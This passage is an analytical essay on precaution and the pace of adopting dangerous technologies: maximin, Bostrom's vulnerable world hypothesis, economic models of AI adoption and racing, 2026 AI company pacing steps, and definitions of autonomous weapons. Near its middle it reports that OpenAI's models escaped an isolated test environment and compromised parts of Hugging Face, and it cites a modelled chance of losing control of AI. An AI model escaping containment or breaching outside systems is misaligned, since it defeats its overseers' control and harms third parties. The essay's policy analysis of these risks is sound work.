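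Sunstein rejects another common criticism, that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite dislike of risk. Critics imagine a person who refuses a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a one in a million chance of something terrible. He answers that the rule is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. However, he concedes that complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can usually say something about the odds, for instance that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 5%.

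Even a rough range of benefits can be enough to justify a rule. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without knowing how likely each value in that range is. Regulators can treat a catastrophe similarly by asking how likely it would have to be to justify a ban. The chemical in the last section would bring benefits worth $1 billion and might destroy fisheries worth $5 trillion. Leaving the smaller spill aside, a ban is better on average if the chance of that loss is above 1 in 5,000. As with the decision to wait in that section, experts don't need to agree on the exact probability.

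Sunstein still thinks governments should sometimes use maximin. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and caution does not itself bring very large losses. When the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn would be imprudent, he supports strong protective measures and accepts that they may turn out to be excessive ("well, so be it").

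His objection adds a requirement to the argument from catastrophe but does not refute it. The requirement is hard to apply early, when people know little about what a technology will be good for. The political theorist Jon Elster recommended maximin for nuclear power in 1983, and Gardiner suggested in 2006 that it suited genetically modified crops. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. Elster had dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options", which suggests that confident judgments about how little a ban would sacrifice, or how good its alternatives will be, can be wrong.

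### Disasters that are merely imaginable

The philosopher Neil Manson described an extreme rule, the catastrophe principle, under which governments should act against any activity that could possibly cause a catastrophe, however thin the evidence. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and believing demands little. The usual reply is that a different god might punish believers. Once any possible god counts, the wager supports following any religion or none.

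The same happens with disasters. Someone might argue that burning oil could lead to human extinction, so everyone must stop at once. Someone else can answer that stopping at once could wreck the world economy and start a nuclear war, and that the resulting nuclear winter could also lead to human extinction. If the mere possibility of extinction is enough to justify a policy, the two arguments cancel out, and the decision has to rest on ordinary costs and benefits.

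If the stories don't cancel out, policy will depend on whichever one describes the worst catastrophe. A one in a trillion chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 0.008 deaths, which hardly justifies any expense. If we also count the ten million billion future people who would never be born, the expected toll rises to 10,000 without any new evidence. Advocates can therefore make a tiny probability outweigh any real benefit by assuming a larger future population.

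Manson proposed that a catastrophic effect "cannot rationally compel us to impose" a remedy unless we know that the remedy would not be catastrophic. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay that quotes the passage, argues that this clause does not rescue the catastrophe principle. One reason to agree is that people can always imagine a remedy turning out to be disastrous, so no remedy could ever satisfy the clause. The clause works much better if the danger and the remedy have to meet the same standard of evidence.

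Gardiner supplies such a standard by counting only threats that are "in some appropriate sense 'realistic'". Sunstein correctly points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic is judging its probability to be very low, and so is not in complete ignorance of the odds. This does little to weaken the argument, because a scientist may be unable to say whether the probability of a danger is closer to 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000 and still be confident that it isn't 1 in a trillion.

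In practice, a threat is credible if someone can describe, step by step, how the harm would come about from causes scientists already know to exist. By this standard, CFCs were a credible threat years before the ozone hole, because chemists had shown how chlorine breaks down ozone. Mirror bacteria are also a credible threat, because biologists understand how immune systems recognize bacteria and why mirror-image ones might escape detection. Such an account is much weaker than proof and can turn out to be wrong, as the fears about recombinant DNA mostly did. But requiring one rules out rival disaster scenarios that someone has merely imagined.

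### Could Thierer's test ever allow an advance rule?

Thierer would guard against bans based on imaginary disasters by demanding much more evidence. His test, described in the first section, allows a ban only when its supporters can show that the risk is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. No imaginary disaster would meet this test, but a real one without precedent could hardly meet it either. In 1987, supporters of the Montreal Protocol could have argued that ozone loss was tangible, hard to reverse and potentially catastrophic. They would have struggled to show that it was highly probable, and it was not immediate because the damage would have grown over decades.

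In his post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer says that governments are right to restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas, but that it would be imprudent to ban all new artificial intelligence for fear of a *Terminator*-like future. Any one buyer of uranium is very unlikely to make a bomb. A bomb becomes highly probable only when the risk is added up over everyone who might buy uranium, as with the risk from hundreds of laboratories in the last section.

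Read this way, the test can allow an advance rule for a technology that would spread to very many people. It still could not allow an advance rule for a technology whose danger lies in a single event, such as the release of a mirror bacterium. Even the uranium example has a precedent, since everyone knew after Hiroshima what the material could do.

The test also fits poorly with Thierer's view that "all roads lead back to improved benefit-cost analysis". Benefit-cost analysis does not ignore losses below a minimum probability, and, as in the fisheries example, an unlikely loss can count for more than a likely one.

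Thierer's test, which he reserves for outright bans, is still partly right because a ban can do serious harm. His example is Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene to help prevent vitamin A deficiency. He blames opposition from activists and regulators for delaying it. It makes sense to require more evidence for limits that would do more harm. Requiring a harm to be "immediate" is also reasonable when a distant harm would give warning and leave time to respond. But requiring catastrophe to be both "highly probable" and "immediate" before any ban comes close to requiring that it has already begun.

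### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck rather than by good policy.

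Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have discovered it, and they could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world.

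Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Present governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, states cannot reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

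Persuading some of the would-be destroyers to give up would reduce the risk only a little. Suppose nobody knows whether it would take one person or 10,000 to devastate the world with a new weapon, and each tenfold interval in that range is equally likely. Halving the number of willing people then makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom estimates that the risk would fall by 5% or 10%.

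He sees only one general solution to dangers of this kind, which is policing good enough to catch everybody in time. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police or a drone. He estimates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of its output. For dangers that come from states, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, he thinks a strong form of global governance would be necessary. Because neither could be built quickly, he suggests that waiting for a clear warning may mean acting too late.

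The objection looks most alarming here, since reasoning from possible catastrophe seems to lead to watching everyone all the time. Bostrom says only that the hypothesis gives one reason for such measures, and that he has not weighed it against the reasons on the other side. He also says it might be prudent to start with smaller steps, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers instead of selling everyone a machine.

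Critics have attacked both Bostrom's hypothesis and his remedy. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom can reply that if a weapon is easy enough to make, it doesn't take many. If one person in a million were willing, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

Another essay, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that dangerous inventions have antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, could defeat a biological attack without anyone spying on laboratories. If every dangerous invention has an antidote that can be discovered, faster and broader research makes it more likely that the antidote comes in time. But this assumes that a technologically mature world would be safe, which is much of what is in dispute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*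 (2025) argues that defensive technology would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and that some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against.

The essay on Enlightenment values is more persuasive about imprecise rules. Bostrom suggests discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper method would make bombs easier to build. The essay replies that companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want the method for power stations, would obey a ban, while North Korea and Iran probably would not. The ban could then slow peaceful uses more than dangerous ones.

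The remedy also carries its own catastrophic risk. The essay points out that many of the deadliest events in history were states killing or starving their own people. A world government with perfect surveillance would face no outside rival and could crush any opposition. *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter on the study of human extinction, uses the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. The technical obstacles to such a system are shrinking. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that artificial intelligence greatly reduces the cost and labor of mass surveillance, and that predictive policing lets governments repress people before they have acted.

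The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that totalitarian control may create some of the people it is meant to stop. He takes the idea from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist who suffered in China's Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. More practically, he suggests that researchers could map which technologies lead to which others and identify dangerous ones before anyone develops them, rather than treat invention as a blind draw.

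I think these criticisms weaken the case for the Panopticon more than the hypothesis itself. Some inventions may well be too dangerous to leave to individual good sense. But the Panopticon fails Manson's clause even with a strict standard of evidence, because there are many historical examples of how it could go wrong. Bostrom's smaller steps would reduce some of the same dangers without that risk.

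### A legal duty to act

Lawyers have started to apply this kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, and on the right to life in human rights law, which they read as requiring states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. If they are right, the basic legal framework for controlling AI development already exists without a new treaty.

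They accept that scientists disagree about how likely the danger is, and rely on the view that the risk is not zero. This is the weak point in their argument, because the risk from almost anything is not zero, and a duty based on that alone would face every objection above. They also cite better evidence, a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such expert opinion is some evidence that the danger is realistic, though it would be stronger with an account of how the harm would happen.

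The legal status of precaution is also less settled than Druzin and colleagues' conclusion requires, and they acknowledge that its exact contours are still in dispute. If the duty followed the wording of the Rio Declaration, it would cover only cost-effective measures. One state could then accept the duty and argue that testing requirements were enough, while another argued for a complete halt.

### Five conditions

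The argument from catastrophe survives these objections in a narrower form. It can justify an advance rule when all of the following are true.

1. **There is a credible mechanism.** Someone can explain step by step how the harm would come about, using known causes. The explanation need not give a probability.
2. **The harm would be vast and hard to reverse.** Otherwise governments can usually let people learn from experience and compare costs with benefits in the ordinary way.
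3. **The limit would lower the risk.** It has to bind the people who are likely to cause the harm, and not only those who obey rules anyway.
4. **The cost of the limit is not itself ruinous.** The limit must not create a comparable danger or give up benefits on a comparable scale, and people have to judge its dangers by the same standard of evidence.
5. **No cheaper measure would do.** If a safeguard, a license or a cap on numbers would remove most of the danger, the case for a ban fails.

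Four earlier examples show how the conditions work.

| Condition | Phase-out of CFCs | Ban on making mirror bacteria | Permanent ban on recombinant DNA in 1974 | Worldwide surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible mechanism | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not for any particular invention |
| Vast, lasting harm | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes, by definition |
| Lowers the risk | Yes, with trade restrictions | Yes, while few groups could make them | Yes, if all countries joined | Uncertain |
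| Cost not ruinous | Yes, once substitutes existed | Yes | Doubtful, because of lost medicines | No |
| No cheaper measure | Yes, though it began with partial cuts | None known | No, containment was enough | No, narrower controls come first |

Reasonable people can disagree about what counts as credible or ruinous under these conditions. A proposal that fails one of them may still be good policy. Exhaust standards would fail the second condition, but they are worth having because the benefits of cleaner air exceed their cost. Their supporters have to show this with ordinary evidence about costs and benefits, and cannot rely on the size of a possible disaster.

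## How fast should a useful but dangerous technology be adopted?

The last of those five conditions rules out a ban when a cheaper measure would remove most of the danger. One such measure is to let a technology spread slowly. Governments can open it to some industries before others, or limit how much a company may enlarge it each year, and change the pace as they learn more. Since 2023 economists have built several models of the best pace, mostly for artificial intelligence (AI). The results range from decades of delay to immediate adoption, largely because the models rest on different assumptions about how people discover a danger.

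### Moving one sector at a time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, in which harmful uses come to light at a random date. If the disaster happens, every sector still using the technology suffers damage year after year. Only some sectors can switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

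In this model, people learn about the risk just by waiting. If a disaster is possible, it has a fixed chance of striking each year, so each quiet year makes it less likely that one is possible. Suppose people start out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is possible, and that a possible disaster has about a 10% chance of striking each year. After eight quiet years, their 20% belief falls to about 10%.

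A government that wants the best average outcome should move a sector to the new technology when the yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly loss. Suppose the old technology produces 1 unit a year and the new one 1.5, so adopting now gains 0.5 units a year. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 4%, and people discount the future by 5% a year. The old technology's future output is then worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 33 units, in today's terms. A sector that cannot switch back after a disaster loses this output permanently.

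The sector also suffers the damage. If the damage is 1.2 times the sector's output, the net loss is 0.3 a year and grows by 4% a year, so its present value is 0.3/(0.05 − 0.04), or 30. This brings the total loss to about 63. The chance of suffering it in any one year is 1%, which is the product of a 20% chance that a disaster is possible, a 10% chance that it strikes that year, and a 50% chance that the sector cannot switch back. The expected loss is therefore 0.63 a year, more than the gain of 0.5, so the sector should wait. If the damage were 1.1 times output, the expected loss would be 0.48 and the sector should adopt the technology.

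Acemoglu and Lensman call the break-even level of damage L and give a formula for it:

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Highest damage, per unit of the new technology's quality, at which a sector should adopt | To be found |
| α | A sector's output per unit of the new technology's quality | 1 |
| q | Quality gap: the natural logarithm of new quality divided by old, so e^(−q) is old quality divided by new | e^(−q) = 1/1.5, about 0.67 |
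| ρ | Yearly discount rate | 5% |
| gN, gO | Yearly growth of the new and the old technology | 4% and 2% |
| μ | Present belief that there will be a disaster | 20% |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster strikes, if there is one | 10% |
| η | Probability that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |

On the right-hand side, 0.33/0.01 is about 33.3 and 0.67/0.03 is about 22.2, a difference of 11.1. Multiplying by ρ − gN, or 0.01, gives 0.11, so L is 1.11. If the sectors' damage levels are spread evenly from 1 to 2, 11% of sectors are below L and should adopt now.

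The share of sectors that should adopt depends heavily on how likely people think a disaster is. If they put the probability at 10% instead of 20%, L would be 1.44 and 44% of sectors should adopt. If it took eight years without a disaster to lower their estimate to 10%, the share would be about 67%, because the new technology would also have pulled further ahead of the old one.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

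If the new technology improved by 3% a year instead of 4%, L would be 1.22 and 22% of sectors should adopt it now, twice as many as at 4%. This seems counterintuitive, since a technology that improves faster is more valuable.

A faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly if its damage grows with its capabilities. Better language models, for example, write better disinformation. When the technology grows by 4% a year instead of 3%, so do a trapped sector's losses, and with a discount rate of 5% their present value doubles. The gain from adopting this year is 0.5 in both cases. Delay also matters less for a fast-growing technology, because most of its benefits lie far in the future and people lose only a small part of them by starting late. As growth approaches the discount rate, the share of sectors that should adopt falls to zero.

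The result reverses if the damage is so small that a sector's output exceeds it even after a disaster. Faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner. Irreversibility is just as important. If every sector could switch back at once, η would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

Acemoglu and Lensman also tried figures closer to forecasts for AI, with damage of one to five times output and a disaster that would take 20 years to arrive on average. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. These times are long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from it at first. Although full adoption should take longer when growth is faster, the first sectors should adopt sooner, after about 9 years rather than 18 by their formula.

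In this model, the disaster arrives on the same date whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Slow adoption limits how much of the economy the disaster affects but does not make it less likely. This assumption suits a harm that stays within the sectors using the technology, such as unreliable software, but not a mirror bacterium, because one laboratory could release it and the damage would reach people who had never used the technology.

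### Learning by using

The economist Joshua Gans objected that some harms appear only when people use a technology. In his two-period model, from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology, so nobody learns anything if nobody adopts it.

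Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But full adoption reveals whether the harm is real, and if people can reverse adoption, they continue only in the safe case. The second period is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.63, on average. This outweighs the first-period loss, so adoption is worthwhile overall, though a society that ignored the value of learning would reject it.

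If adoption is irreversible, the same society should not adopt at all. If the chance of harm is 20%, it should adopt partially, at about 69%, and finish adopting in the second period if no harm appears. Slow adoption is therefore best in the middle range, where the technology looks good on balance but people could not undo a mistake.

Gans mostly had in mind harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which a society can notice and survive. For these harms, his argument is a strong reply to anyone who would use Acemoglu and Lensman to justify waiting, because their result assumes that people learn something by waiting. His argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because people may discover the danger only when the disaster happens.

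### Growth against extinction

Neither of these models includes extinction, but Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) does. In the earlier version that Acemoglu and Lensman describe, AI raises growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. The best choice depends mainly on how strongly people dislike risk and whether the value of consumption has an upper limit. Both depend on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

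The table shows the largest extinction risk a person should accept in return for much higher consumption, if a year of life at today's standard of living is worth six times what a person consumes in that year.

| How extra consumption loses value | Ten times richer | A hundred times richer |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds as much as the last | 28% | 43% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 13% | 14% |

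In the first row, becoming ten times richer raises the value of a year from 6 to 8.3, so the gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival is above 6/8.3, or 72%. In the second row, the value of a year can never exceed 7, so no amount of wealth justifies a risk above about 14%.

In Jones's analysis, lives saved also matter. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra wealth does. If a technology left incomes unchanged but doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80, someone who cared only about expected years of life would accept any risk of immediate death below 50%. So two people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about using it if one expects cheaper goods and the other expects cures.

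These percentages are very high, and they count only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and a government that gave them any weight would accept much less risk. A person's willingness to risk their own life also doesn't give them a right to risk everyone else's.

### When firms know more than regulators

The analysis so far assumes that a government sets the pace of adoption and counts all the damage. Firms count only the part they bear themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman suppose, as an illustration, that a firm bears the square root of the damage it does, so that one causing damage of 1.21 bears 1.1. In the example with 4% growth, 23% of sectors would then adopt at once instead of 11%.

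A yearly tax equal to the expected damage that a firm causes but does not bear would correct this. For the firm that causes 1.21 and bears 1.1, the tax is 11% of output, enough to make it wait. But the right tax differs between sectors, and a uniform rate cannot change the order in which they adopt. Social media platforms, for example, might profit from AI that is very bad for democracy, and under a uniform rate they would still be among the first to use it. In such cases Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, where sectors with low social damage choose freely and the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date.

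Taxes have a worse problem when firms know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, studied the worst case for a regulator who does not know what a firm will learn or how quickly. That case is a rare and extreme harm, such as an engineered pandemic. As long as the harm has not happened, the firm grows slightly more confident that the technology is safe, and it stays confident enough to pay the tax and continue when a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped. With an ordinary tax on each unit of development, the loss to society can be arbitrarily large. A hard upper limit on development prevents this because the firm has to stop there however confident it is.

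In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) describe a regulator that limits how far a firm may develop a technology and resets the limit each period. The limit is how far the regulator would take the technology itself, given what it has learned so far from use and the passing of time. Up to that limit, the firm chooses freely and pays nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm may be learning. If there are finitely many levels of development, this policy is also the only one with that guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

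The proof relies on firms being keener on the technology than society is. A firm that adopts up to the limit does what the regulator would have done. A firm that stops short has usually seen bad news or expects to learn something by waiting, and a reason strong enough to restrain the firm also justifies restraint for society. A tax on adoption below the limit would make stopping short a less reliable sign of danger, since a firm might stop only to avoid the tax. Other incentives could have the same effect. The suppliers of implant materials who withdrew in the 1990s feared lawsuits, so their withdrawal was a poor guide to how dangerous the implants were.

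A guarantee for the worst case may mean giving up large benefits in ordinary cases, and it is only as good as the regulator's knowledge. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

### Races

A firm that wants to slow down may fear that a rival will not. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied when two such firms would hold back without a government rule. In their model, each firm chooses its speed from moment to moment, while safety research, which neither controls, advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

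Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and by 10% a year without risk if both keep to the pace of safety research, which is half as fast. Racing is worse for both if it brings a risk of disaster above about 10% a year. Even so, each may be tempted to race, because a firm that pulls ahead alone also takes profits from its rival.

Fudenberg and Koh found that the firms in their model always race when the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is easier when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. Secrecy makes it harder, since a firm that can hide its progress has time to build a large lead before the other responds. The modeled firms count only their own lost profits, so firms that also cared about the victims would hold back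 more readily. But the modeled firms also know the true risk, and a real firm that underestimates it may race when it should not.

A model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not Joshua Gans), is gloomier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three AI companies competing to be first through the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In the model, racing gets them through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI. A research limit binding all three companies, chosen for their joint benefit, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If only one company kept to that limit, its rivals would slow down only partly, and most of the benefit would be lost.

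These numbers describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies in the model would race at the speed he had assumed. The model therefore can't show that competition makes real companies race, but it does show how little one company can achieve alone if competition is that strong.

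The companies in Gan's model keep racing at a level of danger that would seem to favor restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. One likely reason is that Gan's companies each choose their research effort only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. If so, measures that let rivals see each other's progress could do a lot to encourage restraint, even without a limit on speed.

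### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the risk of extinction or similar disaster that each company may create, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. It also estimates that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped. A government might therefore promise both to keep the risk under a cap and to delay AI by no more than a year.

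Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates when a rule can both keep risk below a ceiling and meet a development deadline. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all of a company's computers working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends this to 30, so a rule can meet both requirements. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both.

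One workable plan is to spend a year on safety research alone and then follow the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to the schedule and can put the rest into safety. With this plan, the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had over five years.

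Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. His baseline comes from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that outside assessment could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. A regulator could not use such numbers to set a deadline, but the conflict between the two promises does not depend on them. The less people know about how to make a technology safe, the longer a strict ceiling on risk will delay it.

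Extra time can also add risk. Gan separates the danger of using a powerful model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which comes with each advance, however quickly it is made. Going slowly increases the first danger and reduces the second only if researchers use the time to make the next model safer.

### Protective technologies first

This is why some writers care more about the order of inventions than about their speed. Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Biologists did something like this after Asilomar, when they held back certain experiments until a safer strain of bacteria existed.

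Suppose a dangerous technology already exists and brings a 2% risk of catastrophe each year until researchers finish a defense against it. If the defense takes ten years, the total risk is about 18%. If all research went twice as fast, the defense would take five years and the total risk would be about 10%. Slowing all research would raise the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a similar finding by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that faster progress can lower total risk when standing still is not safe. If the dangerous technology does not exist yet, people can avoid the risk altogether by building the defense first.

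Gan applied the idea to an AI company that can divert computers to safety research from either serving customers or making its models more capable. Diverting them from customers, mostly early on, cut the chance of catastrophe in his scenario from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk was lower. Customers received 11.5% less service over the period than they otherwise would have. Also slowing capabilities work lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point, even under the best such rule he tested. Early safety research is worth more because its findings protect every later model.

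Safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable because the same work can do both, just as a mirror-image ribosome could be used both for drug research and to create a mirror cell. A company told to spend more on safety would also have an incentive to relabel work it was already doing as safety research.

### What AI companies did in 2026

In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a 2023 call for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI now seemed premature, because stronger systems had caused no significant harm. Their own earlier work had warned about this kind of evidence, an absence of disasters. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated computer environment during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

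OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also suspected that a coming model, Astra, could carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks, and it put its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. This is close to what Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, because it combines waiting with learning from small-scale use. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. When it published the post, the company was still holding back many of the computing jobs involving Astra until they met its new security requirements.

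Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, went further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), who had become convinced of this partly because AI had advanced so quickly since the summer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as hoping for "an extra year or two", much longer than a two-week pause, to make AI safer before it reaches critical levels of capability.

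Amodei's plan has three steps, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate with one another. Finally, governments would seek a worldwide agreement, possibly with a "speed limit" on how fast AI improves itself. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. That step may matter more than it seems to, because secrecy undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and evaluators inside the companies would make progress harder to hide.

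The later steps are harder. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons, and that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Military rivalry makes this harder. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead, which is a reasonable worry because large companies cope with new rules more easily than small ones.

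On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes from his racing model that the accord will not slow them, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some releases but that "neither is stopping." The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is racing in the hope that rivals will copy its safety practices, and that its racing pushes them to race too.

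An adjustable limit on the speed of adoption would also need somebody who can adjust it in time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. American nuclear rules took decades to loosen after Three Mile Island, which gives the comparison some support.

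## What are autonomous weapons, and what rules apply to them now?

Armed forces have used weapons that select their own targets for more than a century. A contact mine explodes when a ship's hull touches it, without anyone's approval, and governments agreed on the first limits on such mines in 1907. Since then, weapons have become cheaper and can recognize far more kinds of target and search for them over much greater distances. Arguments about autonomous weapons therefore cover some that have been in service for decades and others that nobody has yet fielded on a large scale, and people who disagree are often talking about different weapons.

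### Defining them by what they do

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon compares this with a "target profile", a general description of what it should strike, and attacks when the two match. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The definition does not require AI, so it can cover a weapon triggered by a pressure plate, which has a very crude target profile.

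The American definition is almost the same. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. But it excludes mines, and it classes weapons as "semi-autonomous" if they attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. For example, an aircraft releases sensor-fused munitions over a column of tanks, and each munition searches for a vehicle below it. The ICRC lists these munitions as autonomous because nobody picks the individual vehicle, but they would probably be semi-autonomous under the directive because an operator selected the column.

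The table puts some examples in rough order, starting with the weapons that leave least to the machine.

| Weapon | What a person decides | ICRC | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely flown drone | The target and the moment of attack | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone with automatic final guidance | The target, which the drone then follows by itself | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
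| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | When to switch on automatic fire, and when to stop it | Autonomous | Autonomous, under supervision |
| Sensor-fused munition | The group of vehicles | Autonomous | Probably semi-autonomous |
| Mine | Where to lay it | Autonomous, in a rudimentary way | Outside the directive |
| Loitering munition that homes in on radars | The search area and the type of target | Autonomous | Autonomous |
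| System that hunts vehicles or people over a wide area | The area, the time limit and the target profile | Autonomous | Autonomous |

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives on it. Some have a pilot who chooses the target, and only those that select targets without a pilot belong near the bottom of the table.

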